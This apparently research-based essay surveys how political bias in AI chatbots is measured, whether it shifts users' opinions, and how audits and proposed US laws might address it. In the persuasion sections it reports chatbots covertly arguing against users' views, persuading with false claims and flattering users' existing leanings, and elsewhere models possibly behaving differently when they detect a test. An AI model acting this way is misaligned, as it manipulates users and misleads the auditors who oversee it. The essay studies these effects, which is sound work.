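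The LessWrong essay reports a similar disagreement in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5 tended to count an answer as presenting both sides if it mentioned right-leaning ideas, even when the answer gave them little credence, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The author reviewed 20 of the disputed answers and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

The graders may all share a bias, since their makers train them on much the same internet, and neither high agreement between models nor one person's spot checks can rule that out. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's method could help test for it by having Republicans and Democrats read the same 250 pairs without knowing which model wrote them. If both groups mostly agreed with Claude's verdicts, there would be much less reason to worry about a shared bias.

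### Votes, politicians and news articles

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because many have a correct answer. The researcher gives the model a task that isn't openly about its opinions, then checks whether the model makes more mistakes about one political side than the other.

Parliamentary votes are a good example because predictions can be checked against an official record. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, gave models speeches from the European Parliament and had them predict how each speaker voted. The models did better with members of centrist groups than with the far left or the far right. This differs from the left lean in other tests, and it may not reflect a political preference. Centrist groups are usually part of the majority, so a model that guesses "in favour" too often will be right about them more often. A researcher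 could separate the two explanations by comparing the models' accuracy on votes that the centre won with their accuracy on votes that it lost.

Predicting a politician's vote also differs from casting one, because a model could predict conservatives' votes very accurately and still never vote with them. In Barmettler's Swiss experiment, models chose how they would vote themselves, and there was no correct answer.

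Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu ran by far the largest practical test, swapping politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences to produce 1.9 billion data points. The models favoured left-wing politicians, and because only the name changed, the difference must come from the name. If a company had a model sort press coverage into favourable and unfavourable, the model might rate coverage of a left-wing senator as more favourable than coverage of a right-wing one, even if the wording were the same.

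With so many data points, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the result, but other explanations remain. A model may respond to what it has learned about a politician besides their party. If the right-wing politicians on a list include more people with criminal convictions, a model may treat the right worse because of the convictions. Repeating the test with the same names would give the same misleading result. Comparing politicians with similar records, or inventing politicians and giving only their party, would avoid this problem.

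In another practical test, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models label the political lean of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified only 19.2% of "far left" articles and 2.0% of "far right" ones, so they seem to have avoided extreme labels in general and "far right" almost completely. Using such a model to measure a newspaper's balance would give a misleading answer, and a reader who relied on it to flag extreme material would rarely be warned about far-right articles.

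This result also matters when models are used as graders. A grader with the tendency that Sakhawat and colleagues found would rate neutral answers as left-leaning. The usual worry is the opposite, that a left-leaning grader will miss a left lean in the text. Mirrored prompts reduce the risk of mislabeling neutral answers because the grader compares two replies instead of placing each one on a left-right scale.

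### Which sources a chatbot cites

A chatbot that searches the web can also favour one side through its choice of sources, even if its own sentences are neutral. The organisations that check this tend to have an interest in the result. For example, NewsGuard, which audited 168 chatbot answers about elections in September 2026, sells ratings of news sources. A finding that chatbots pick bad sources helps advertise those ratings, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

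The right-leaning Media Research Center has a political interest in the issue. According to Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized*, it has run its own studies, and its president, David Bozell, sees "the next phase of media bias" in the results. Critics quoted in the same report say that chatbots draw on left-leaning outlets and silence opposing views.

These two organisations could judge the same citations differently and both be right by their own standards, because reliability and political lean are separate qualities. A newspaper can report an election accurately and still have a liberal opinion page. A count of "left-wing sources" also depends on who categorised the outlets. In a fairer test, people from both parties would help set the list of outlets and their ratings in advance. The test would then ask mirrored questions and check whether each cited page supports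 the sentence that cites it.

Even a clear imbalance would have several possible causes. The search system may rank large news organisations highly, whatever their politics. Site owners can also tell AI companies not to crawl their sites, so a chatbot may cite one side's outlets more because more of them allow crawling.

### Why one model can look both balanced and partisan

Although they measure different things, the Post's count and Anthropic's mirrored prompts put the four companies they have in common in the same order.

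| Company | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic's test, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

The readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also placed Google at the neutral end and OpenAI at the opposite end. The three tests produced the same two extremes even though they used different questions, model versions and judges. The order of xAI and Anthropic in the middle isn't reliable, because their scores are almost equal in both tests.

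The size of the measured lean differs between the two tests. Grok passed 96% of the mirrored pairs, yet gave only the left's arguments in 40% of its answers to the Post. These results are compatible because in most mirrored prompts the user has already picked a side and the model only has to argue for it well, while the Post's questions let the model pick. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against higher taxes on the wealthy when told which to write, but always recommend higher taxes when asked what should happen. It would get a perfect score on mirrored essays and the worst possible score on the Post's test.

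How the judge treats a mention of the other side matters almost as much. Under the Post's rule, an answer counts as balanced even if it gives three sentences to the case for higher taxes and one to the case against, then recommends raising them. A reader would probably call that answer left-leaning, and OpenAI's grader might mark it down for unequal coverage.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much these choices can matter. Anthropic reported that the model was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. When the Post limited answers to 30 words, the model left out the right's arguments in 13 of 30. It never left them out when it had no word limit and was asked only about live disputes, but about one in six of those answers was still slightly left of centre.

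## Whether a chatbot's lean changes users' opinions

A chatbot that leaves out one side's arguments may still not change anyone's mind. In experiments, conversations with AI have moved opinions by anywhere from about 1 percentage point to more than 20, depending largely on what the researchers told the model to do. Most of the large effects come from models told to persuade, which usually have a whole conversation to argue for a position. They are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot's lean, which favours one side when a user happens to ask about politics.

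### Models told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of the upper range of how much a chatbot can change opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

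| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which suggests that false claims persuade people too.

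Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

A model's persuasiveness is also different from its lean. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, although the two had almost the same share of one-sided answers in the Washington Post's test.

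### Eight weeks of covert argument

Because people seldom open a chatbot to have their politics challenged, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second, a comparison group, used the same chatbot without this modification. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

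Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a political message and accepting it, which helps to explain the gap. A message works only if both happen. In an arranged conversation everyone receives the argument, so the experiment measures only whether they accept it. In everyday use, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets may hardly ever receive a political message.

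The true effect could easily be zero rather than 1 point. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to distinguish the measured effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and a subject that users bring up more often might produce a larger effect.

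A more important limit is that the comparison group also used a chatbot. If the unmodified chatbot already leaned left, all three groups were exposed to that lean, and its effect would cancel out of the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that covert argument adds little to an ordinary chatbot's effect on opinions, but it can't measure that effect itself.

### Ordinary tasks with a biased model

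In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They then got the model's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. The table gives the average change when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

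| Service | Democrats using the conservative model | Republicans using the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

The changes to education were statistically different from those with the neutral model, but some of the smaller changes weren't. All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative one talked more about safety and the liberal one more about fairness.

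In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The biased models usually moved opinions in the direction of their bias. The neutral model also moved members of both parties to the left on the two subjects that liberals usually support. An ordinary chatbot may therefore influence people most when they ask about something they have no firm opinion on, although some participants may have just learned facts that made the liberal position more attractive.

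These biased models were more partisan than a typical chatbot, because Fisher and colleagues had instructed them to take a side, with further instructions for particular topics. They also measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and used a single underlying model that is now very old.

A model can influence users' opinions without holding a conversation. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

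Half a point is an eighth of that scale's range, so the effect is close in size to that of Hackenburg's AI, which had been told to persuade. This is the best evidence that a bias can change opinions without open argument. But everyone in this experiment was writing about the issue and saw the suggestions, whereas users in the eight-week experiment had to raise the topic themselves.

### Whether noticing the bias helps

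In the study by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of the participants who used a biased model recognised the bias. They seemed to be influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected in some comparisons, but this knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about them could explain the difference. In the writing experiment, about three-quarters of participants found the biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, and warning them before or after the task didn't help.

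Warnings work better against open persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a 2026 experiment with 1,500 British adults and 60 policy positions. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made little difference, but disclosing that it was meant to persuade reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on every position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that short warnings helped. Warnings may work better here because someone in an argument can discount what the other side says, while someone writing an essay thinks of the words as their own.

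Telling people that a chatbot is biased can also make them resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less able to correct the misconception when participants had been told it was biased against their party. Speeches like Vance's may therefore weaken chatbots' influence on conservatives, even when the chatbots are right.

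### What the experiments leave out

The longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks, but people may use the same chatbot for years. Research on television gives some reason to think that long exposure matters. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But Fox News is a news channel, and most people use chatbots mainly for other things.

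An experiment on a few thousand people also can't show what happens when hundreds of millions use the same few models. People who watch different channels can compare what they have heard, but if everyone in an office asks the same chatbot about rent control and it never mentions the effect on new building, perhaps no one there will think to raise it. Researchers usually measure agreement with a position, so they would miss this effect. Their survey might find no change in opinion that year, yet the missing fact could affect what people think when the issue comes to a vote. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a report on experiments with chatbots told to promote a candidate, includes a warning that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

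Sycophancy may make a chatbot lean differently for different users. The results of *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ten models, suggest that someone who asks about "death taxes" may get a different account from someone who asks about taxing inheritances, even if neither states their politics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people consulted a model about everyday choices. The model gave significantly more arguments for the user's initial inclination in 23 of 30 tasks, and significantly more against it in only one. If political answers follow the same pattern, chatbots might harden opinions on both sides while barely moving the average, and an experiment that reported only the average would show almost no effect.

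### A small shift in a close vote

Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on higher taxes for the wealthy. Without chatbots, the tax would fail by 5,020,000 votes to 4,980,000. Four million of these voters regularly use chatbots that lean in favour of it. If the lean changes one in a hundred of these users' votes from no to yes, 40,000 votes switch and the tax passes by 5,020,000 to 4,980,000.

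The rate of one in a hundred comes from the eight-week experiment, where the chatbot argued against each participant's view. A chatbot that favours the tax can convert only the users who would have voted no, about half of the total. At the same rate, it would switch about 20,000 votes and produce an almost exact tie.

The other assumptions are at least as doubtful. All the popular chatbots have to lean the same way on this tax, even when a conservative asks. The effect has to last until polling day, people who change their answer in a survey have to change their vote too, and the no campaign must not win any of them back. The vote also has to be extremely close. If the tax were losing by five percentage points, the chatbots would have to convert more than 6% of all their users to change the result.

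### How urgent the problem is

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world, although any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026) also expects, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that persuasive ability will be hard to turn into real influence. If they are right, a chatbot's political lean is mainly a matter of fairness and quality, and governments can wait for better measurements. In that case, a hurried law against bias could harm free speech more than the bias harms elections.

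However, the lack of real-world evidence is reassuring only about large effects. In the referendum example, the chatbots raise the yes vote by 0.4 percentage points, which no ordinary opinion poll could detect.

The case for acting sooner rests on scale and secrecy. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a hypothetical change that makes assistants more soothing in political conversations, which might reduce anger about policing but not about taxes. Outsiders have few ways to tell when companies make changes like this. Owners have already altered a chatbot's politics on purpose, and a single change can reach every user on the same day. Officials who waited for proof that a lean had decided an election might never get it, because they couldn't separate such a small effect from all the other reasons people vote as they do.

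The evidence favours the less urgent view of today's chatbots' default lean. Covert argument is a stronger treatment than a lean, and it hardly changed anyone's opinions in eight weeks. The writing experiment is the main reason for doubt. A longer version, with people using the assistant for their normal work, would be more informative than another study of open persuasion.

Unequal help with persuasion is a more pressing problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a campaign have the same AI, its developer can favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Deliberate persuasion has large effects, which could matter a great deal in the last week before a vote even if they later fade. A model that writes a strong leaflet for a tax rise and a weak one against it could therefore do more political damage than a model that favours the rise when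 asked for its opinion.

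## Whether political bias can be audited

An auditor could check for unequal leaflets by asking a chatbot for both leaflets many times and comparing the results. Certifying that the chatbot is politically neutral would be far harder. A political-bias audit is a repeatable test of political lean, made against a stated standard by someone who must account for the result. Auditors can make mistakes at every step, but most of these have at least a partial remedy.

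### Choosing a standard

An auditor must define "unbiased" before testing anything, because the same answer can pass one of the four common standards and fail another. Suppose a user asks whether tax cuts pay for themselves through faster growth, and the public is evenly split on the question. Most economists think that American tax cuts at today's rates recover only part of the lost revenue, but some politicians disagree. The table compares two possible answers.

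| Standard | "No, growth usually recovers only part of the lost revenue" | "Economists are divided, and both sides have good arguments" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the evidence | Pass | Fail |
| Closeness to public opinion | Fail | Pass |
| Equal treatment of mirrored prompts | Fail, if the model adds this correction only to essays in favour of tax cuts | Pass, if essays on both sides get the same remark |
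| Acceptance by readers of both parties | Probably fail | Probably pass |

An auditor who picks the standard after reading the answers can find the same chatbot biased or unbiased. Writing down beforehand which standard applies to which kind of request prevents this. For example, the auditor can check answers to factual questions against the evidence and use mirrored prompts to test requests to argue a case.

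In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) compare eight ways of approximating neutrality, such as refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, giving all users the same answer, and matching each user's own politics. They rate each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's choices, and none does well on all five. Some approaches also can't be combined. For example, a chatbot that adapts to its users can't give them all the same answer. The paper includes a decision tree for choosing an approach to each question. A fixed tree lets others inspect how the choice was made, but it can reflect its designer's biases, so an auditor who uses one should publish it with the results.

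### Choosing the requests

An audit's requests should resemble what people really ask. A team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to do this before the country's 2026 election. According to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researchers combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and collected just over 148,000 texts from six models. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral on its issue, then compared the models with the parties' campaign positions. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

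The variety of tasks makes this more realistic than a questionnaire. But the finding depends on where the middle of Swedish politics is, and the same texts might look left-wing in Texas. An auditor also chooses the issues, and a list heavy on immigration could give a different result from one heavy on health care.

Real conversations would be the best guide to what an audit should ask, but only the companies have them in large numbers. Volunteers could donate some of their own, or a company could publish how often each political subject comes up. People from both parties should then review the mirrored prompts and remove unfair pairs before any model answers them.

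### Fixing the product and the user

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that software developers use to send it requests. The public uses an app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters, web search and memory of earlier conversations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and app responses to identical prompts for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across tests of general ability, factual reliability, social bias and sycophancy.

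The ranking of the systems also changed. On the test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the app, by 90.8% to 93.9%. When the researchers tried to copy the app's settings by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly, the average gap for the five models concerned shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Although none of the tests was about party politics, and Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the app and the API used the same version of each model, an auditor who wants to describe the app has to test it directly.

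A standard correction to API results wouldn't work either, because the gap between API and app results can go in either direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app.

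When a chatbot has memory, its answers may depend on the user, so an auditor is testing both. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes how a Princeton University group measured this effect in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted election questions to each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between two answers in the same setting shows how much answers vary by chance, and any further difference between the settings is the effect of memory.

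With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. The figures are preliminary. Some answers differed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated neutral with memory off, but one that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. Turning memory off doesn't make the user anonymous, because ChatGPT often still has access to their name and general location.

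An auditor should therefore report separate results for several kinds of user. Törnberg and Schimmel drew the same conclusion from their experiment on sycophancy.

Web search also complicates an audit. In NewsGuard's September 2026 audit of seven chatbots, 48.2% of 168 election answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An auditor who switched search off to get stable results would have missed these citations. With search on, the answers may change with the day's news, so the auditor has to save every cited page with the answer.

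A model may also recognise that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual. It is unclear whether this happens with political questions. Törnberg and Schimmel report that when the asker claimed to be an AI audit researcher, the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within five percentage points of the share for an unnamed asker. Audits may not affect the answers, or the experiment may have compared two apparent audits, since the models mostly took the unnamed asker for a researcher or pollster too. Asking the questions through ordinary users' accounts, as the Princeton group did, makes a test harder to recognise, and mixing them with requests for recipes and spreadsheets would make it harder still.

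### Scoring the answers

People often disagree about how to score an answer. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues gave scores for individual replies that correlated at only 0.41. Narrower questions should help. Fu and colleagues had AI judges mark four faults separately:

- treating one position as the only defensible one
- using loaded wording, or hedging only one side's claims
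- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
- making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence

If judges mark each fault separately, a company that disputes its score can at least see which fault they found. The judges shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which user received it. In the Princeton study, two models from different companies rated all four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which answers had used memory.

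The judges' political lean is harder to remove. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, used Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral as judges, partly because their politics differ. But according to the paper's summary of earlier research, Claude and DeepSeek lean left, Mistral is centrist by default, and Grok leans left or right depending on the study, so such a panel could still lean left. To check for this, people from both parties should score a sample of the answers, and the auditor should publish how often their scores disagreed with the models' scores.

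### Estimating the error

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 requests from the political right and a separate 1,000 from the left, and it refuses 6% of the first set and 4% of the second. The difference is 2 percentage points, but two other sets of prompts would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary, is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) + (0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), which is about 0.0097, or roughly 1 percentage point. The 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the evidence of unequal treatment is only just strong enough to rule out chance.

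This calculation assumes that every prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Auditors usually get to 1,000 by writing several versions of each question, perhaps ten wordings on each of 100 topics. If the chatbot always refuses either all ten wordings or none, it has refused six topics on one side and four on the other. The standard error is then about 3 percentage points, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance.

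Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per topic. The value of ρ runs from 0, if answers on the same topic are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With ten prompts per topic and a ρ of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the standard error is about 1.9 points. The 95% range is then −1.7 to 5.7 points, so the chatbot might refuse the left more often.

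Testing more topics would fix this, but adding more wordings of the same topics mostly wouldn't. The Swedish test's 148,000 texts, for example, cover only 107 issues. Auditors can also gain precision by comparing the two requests in each pair of mirrored prompts. If the chatbot refused only the right-wing request in 30 of 1,000 pairs and only the left-wing one in 10, the difference would again be 2 points, but its standard error would be about 0.6 points before any correction for repeated topics.

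*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how seven models analyse legally equivalent acts by different countries, took two further precautions. It used a control set of country pairs as a baseline, and all seven models scored as more biased on the main pairs than on the controls. It then recalculated the uncertainty by resampling country pairs instead of scenario templates, and the finding held. An auditor who tests many topics separately also needs to correct for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold a perfectly even-handed model would fail about one in 20 by chance.

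### Publishing and repeating

An auditor should publish the method and most of the questions so others can check the work, but keep a random sample of the questions secret. Hickok warns that companies can optimise for popular tests while their products still have problems in real use. If a model treats 98% of the published question pairs evenly but only 90% of the secret ones, its maker has probably tuned it to the test. The auditor can publish the secret questions after each round and write new ones for the next.

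Audit results also go out of date quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name hadn't changed. Every audit should state its dates and product settings, and the auditor should repeat it after each major update. Some updates are unannounced, but outsiders may be able to detect them. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses the limits of a model's factual knowledge as a fingerprint to test whether an API still matches a reference version. A mismatch would show that an earlier audit may no longer apply, but not that the model's politics had changed.

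### Narrow claims and the broad one

These steps work well for a narrow claim, such as "in October, the free version of this app refused more requests for right-wing leaflets than for left-wing ones." The claim includes a product, a date, a task and a measure, so a rival auditor could repeat the test.

Swapping names supports another claim of this kind, because people of any political view can agree that a model is wrong to judge the same sentence differently when only the politician's name changes. Elbouanani and colleagues tested models on artificial sentences, which might make the results unrealistic. But for one of the Llama models, the bias scores from these sentences correlated at between 0.88 and 0.98 with scores from real news, tweets and other text.

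An auditor can also check whether a company has given its chatbot undisclosed political instructions, by comparing the system prompt in use on a given day with the published one. The auditor needs access to the prompt in use, but doesn't have to decide where the political centre lies. Outsiders can only look for odd behaviour, because published prompts may be incomplete, as Grok's seem to have been in July 2025.

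No number of passed tests can prove the broad claim that a model is neutral, because the claim covers every topic, user, language and future update. A failed test can disprove it under a stated standard. An auditor who finds no faults in 1,000 independent prompts can say only, with 95% confidence, that the true fault rate is below about 0.3%. For a chatbot that answers ten million political questions a day, that could mean up to about 30,000 faulty answers a day.

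Better sampling would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't settle what neutrality is. Fisher and colleagues point out that a moderate view is a political position and that silence tends to favour the stronger side. They conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality in ways that suit the situation. An auditor can likewise certify that a chatbot met a particular standard on a particular set of questions, but should not describe the chatbot as neutral.

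### Who could do the audit

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Sees the system prompts, training methods and real conversations | Has an interest in passing |
| A government agency | Can make disclosure a condition of a contract | Answers to politicians and may see only the government's version |
| Independent researchers | Can publish results that embarrass companies and officials | Can't see behind the app |
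| An independent body with privileged access | Could check hidden instructions and keep some questions secret | Depends on whoever appoints and pays it |

Vendors will always do most of the testing, because only they can test a model every day before its release. But a vendor that writes the questions, runs the test and grades the answers is checking its own work. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who said that evaluations of AI systems should be independent.

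Federal agencies may ask vendors for the results and methods of their bias tests, but agencies often buy models through resellers. In that case, what an agency can learn depends on the developer's cooperation, according to the Office of Management and Budget memo. Agencies also work for an administration that may have strong views about which chatbots are biased.

Researchers are more independent but face practical obstacles. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid burdening the companies' systems. At that rate, sending 2,000 prompts through an app once would take 40 hours. Companies' terms of service may also restrict automated use, which creates legal risk for anyone who repeats the work. Even a perfect test of the app wouldn't show whether a political shift came from a new model, a changed system prompt or the search system.

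A body with privileged access could find out by changing one of these at a time. Congress has a possible model, though it was designed for catastrophic risks rather than political bias. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes a discussion draft that defines "independent verification organizations." Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have since turned one part of the draft into a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

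A similar organisation could examine political lean, but it would need more protection from politicians than an auditor of biological risks does. Both parties could nominate its members, and the companies could pay into a common fund so that none of them hires its own auditor. The organisation should be able to publish findings but not order a company to change its chatbot's answers.

### Proposals to make audits mandatory

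The main American proposal is Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would require every provider of a high-risk AI system to have an independent third party audit it annually for viewpoint discrimination and discrimination based on political affiliation.

An auditor can show that an employer's software marks down applicants who list a Republican student club by changing only the name of the club. "Viewpoint discrimination" by a chatbot is harder to audit because the term could mean almost anything, including the accurate answer about tax cuts. Whether a general chatbot would need an audit for its essays on taxes also depends on the meaning of "high-risk". It might not need one if the term covered only decisions about jobs, loans and the like, as in Colorado's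 repealed law.

Blackburn released the draft on 18 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirement in TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) lists it as "under deliberation". It made no visible progress before the midterms. As of late September, Congress's only plausible action on AI before the elections was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

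The case for a mandatory audit is that voluntary tests let a company choose its own questions or publish nothing. Senator Marsha Blackburn presents regular bias evaluations as a way to protect conservatives. Her office's official summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, says the audits would combat "the consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". That wording states the finding before anyone has done the audit, which is a bad start for a neutral test.

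Most opponents of the draft argue that an official standard of neutrality is itself a means of control. A company that has to pass an audit will train its model to pass, so whoever sets the standard decides what the public reads. If the official test marked "no" as a biased answer to the question about tax cuts, companies would switch to the less accurate "economists are divided", even though no official had banned the better answer.

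Several of these critics usually favour light regulation and have little sympathy for left-leaning chatbots. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) warned that an earlier version of the draft could in practice require a pro-conservative slant while Republicans hold power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field* adds that a future progressive administration could use the same powers for its own "viewpoint policing". The Cato Institute predicts an "AI-audit industrial complex" and would rather let people choose among models with different politics. It also thinks the audits could hurt conservatives, for example by stopping a company from offering a chatbot built around one religion's values.

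Cato's alternative also has a weakness, because competition helps only if customers can tell how the models differ, which requires someone to test them. But a voluntary audit by a newspaper or university could supply that information without giving the government a say in what counts as neutral.

Officials may be able to set a standard for political bias without a new law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning that companies could break the law against unfair or deceptive practices if they design chatbots to produce "ideological objectives" or avoid discriminatory outputs, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An auditor could look for evidence of ordinary deception, such as a company secretly training its chatbot to favour one party while advertising it as impartial. But if the commission decides which objectives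 are ideological, it is setting the standard that the critics fear.

Hageman's bill against AI censorship takes nearly the opposite approach to Blackburn's draft. If Congress passed both, an official who urged a company to correct the bias found in a failed audit might end up in court.

Congress could avoid most of this conflict by requiring audits only of narrow claims. Companies would disclose their chatbots' standing political instructions, and an independent auditor would confirm that these disclosures were complete and publish refusal rates for mirrored requests. No official would have to say where the political centre is or what a model should answer. Someone would still have to decide which requests mirror each other, so the law should not leave that choice to the administration.
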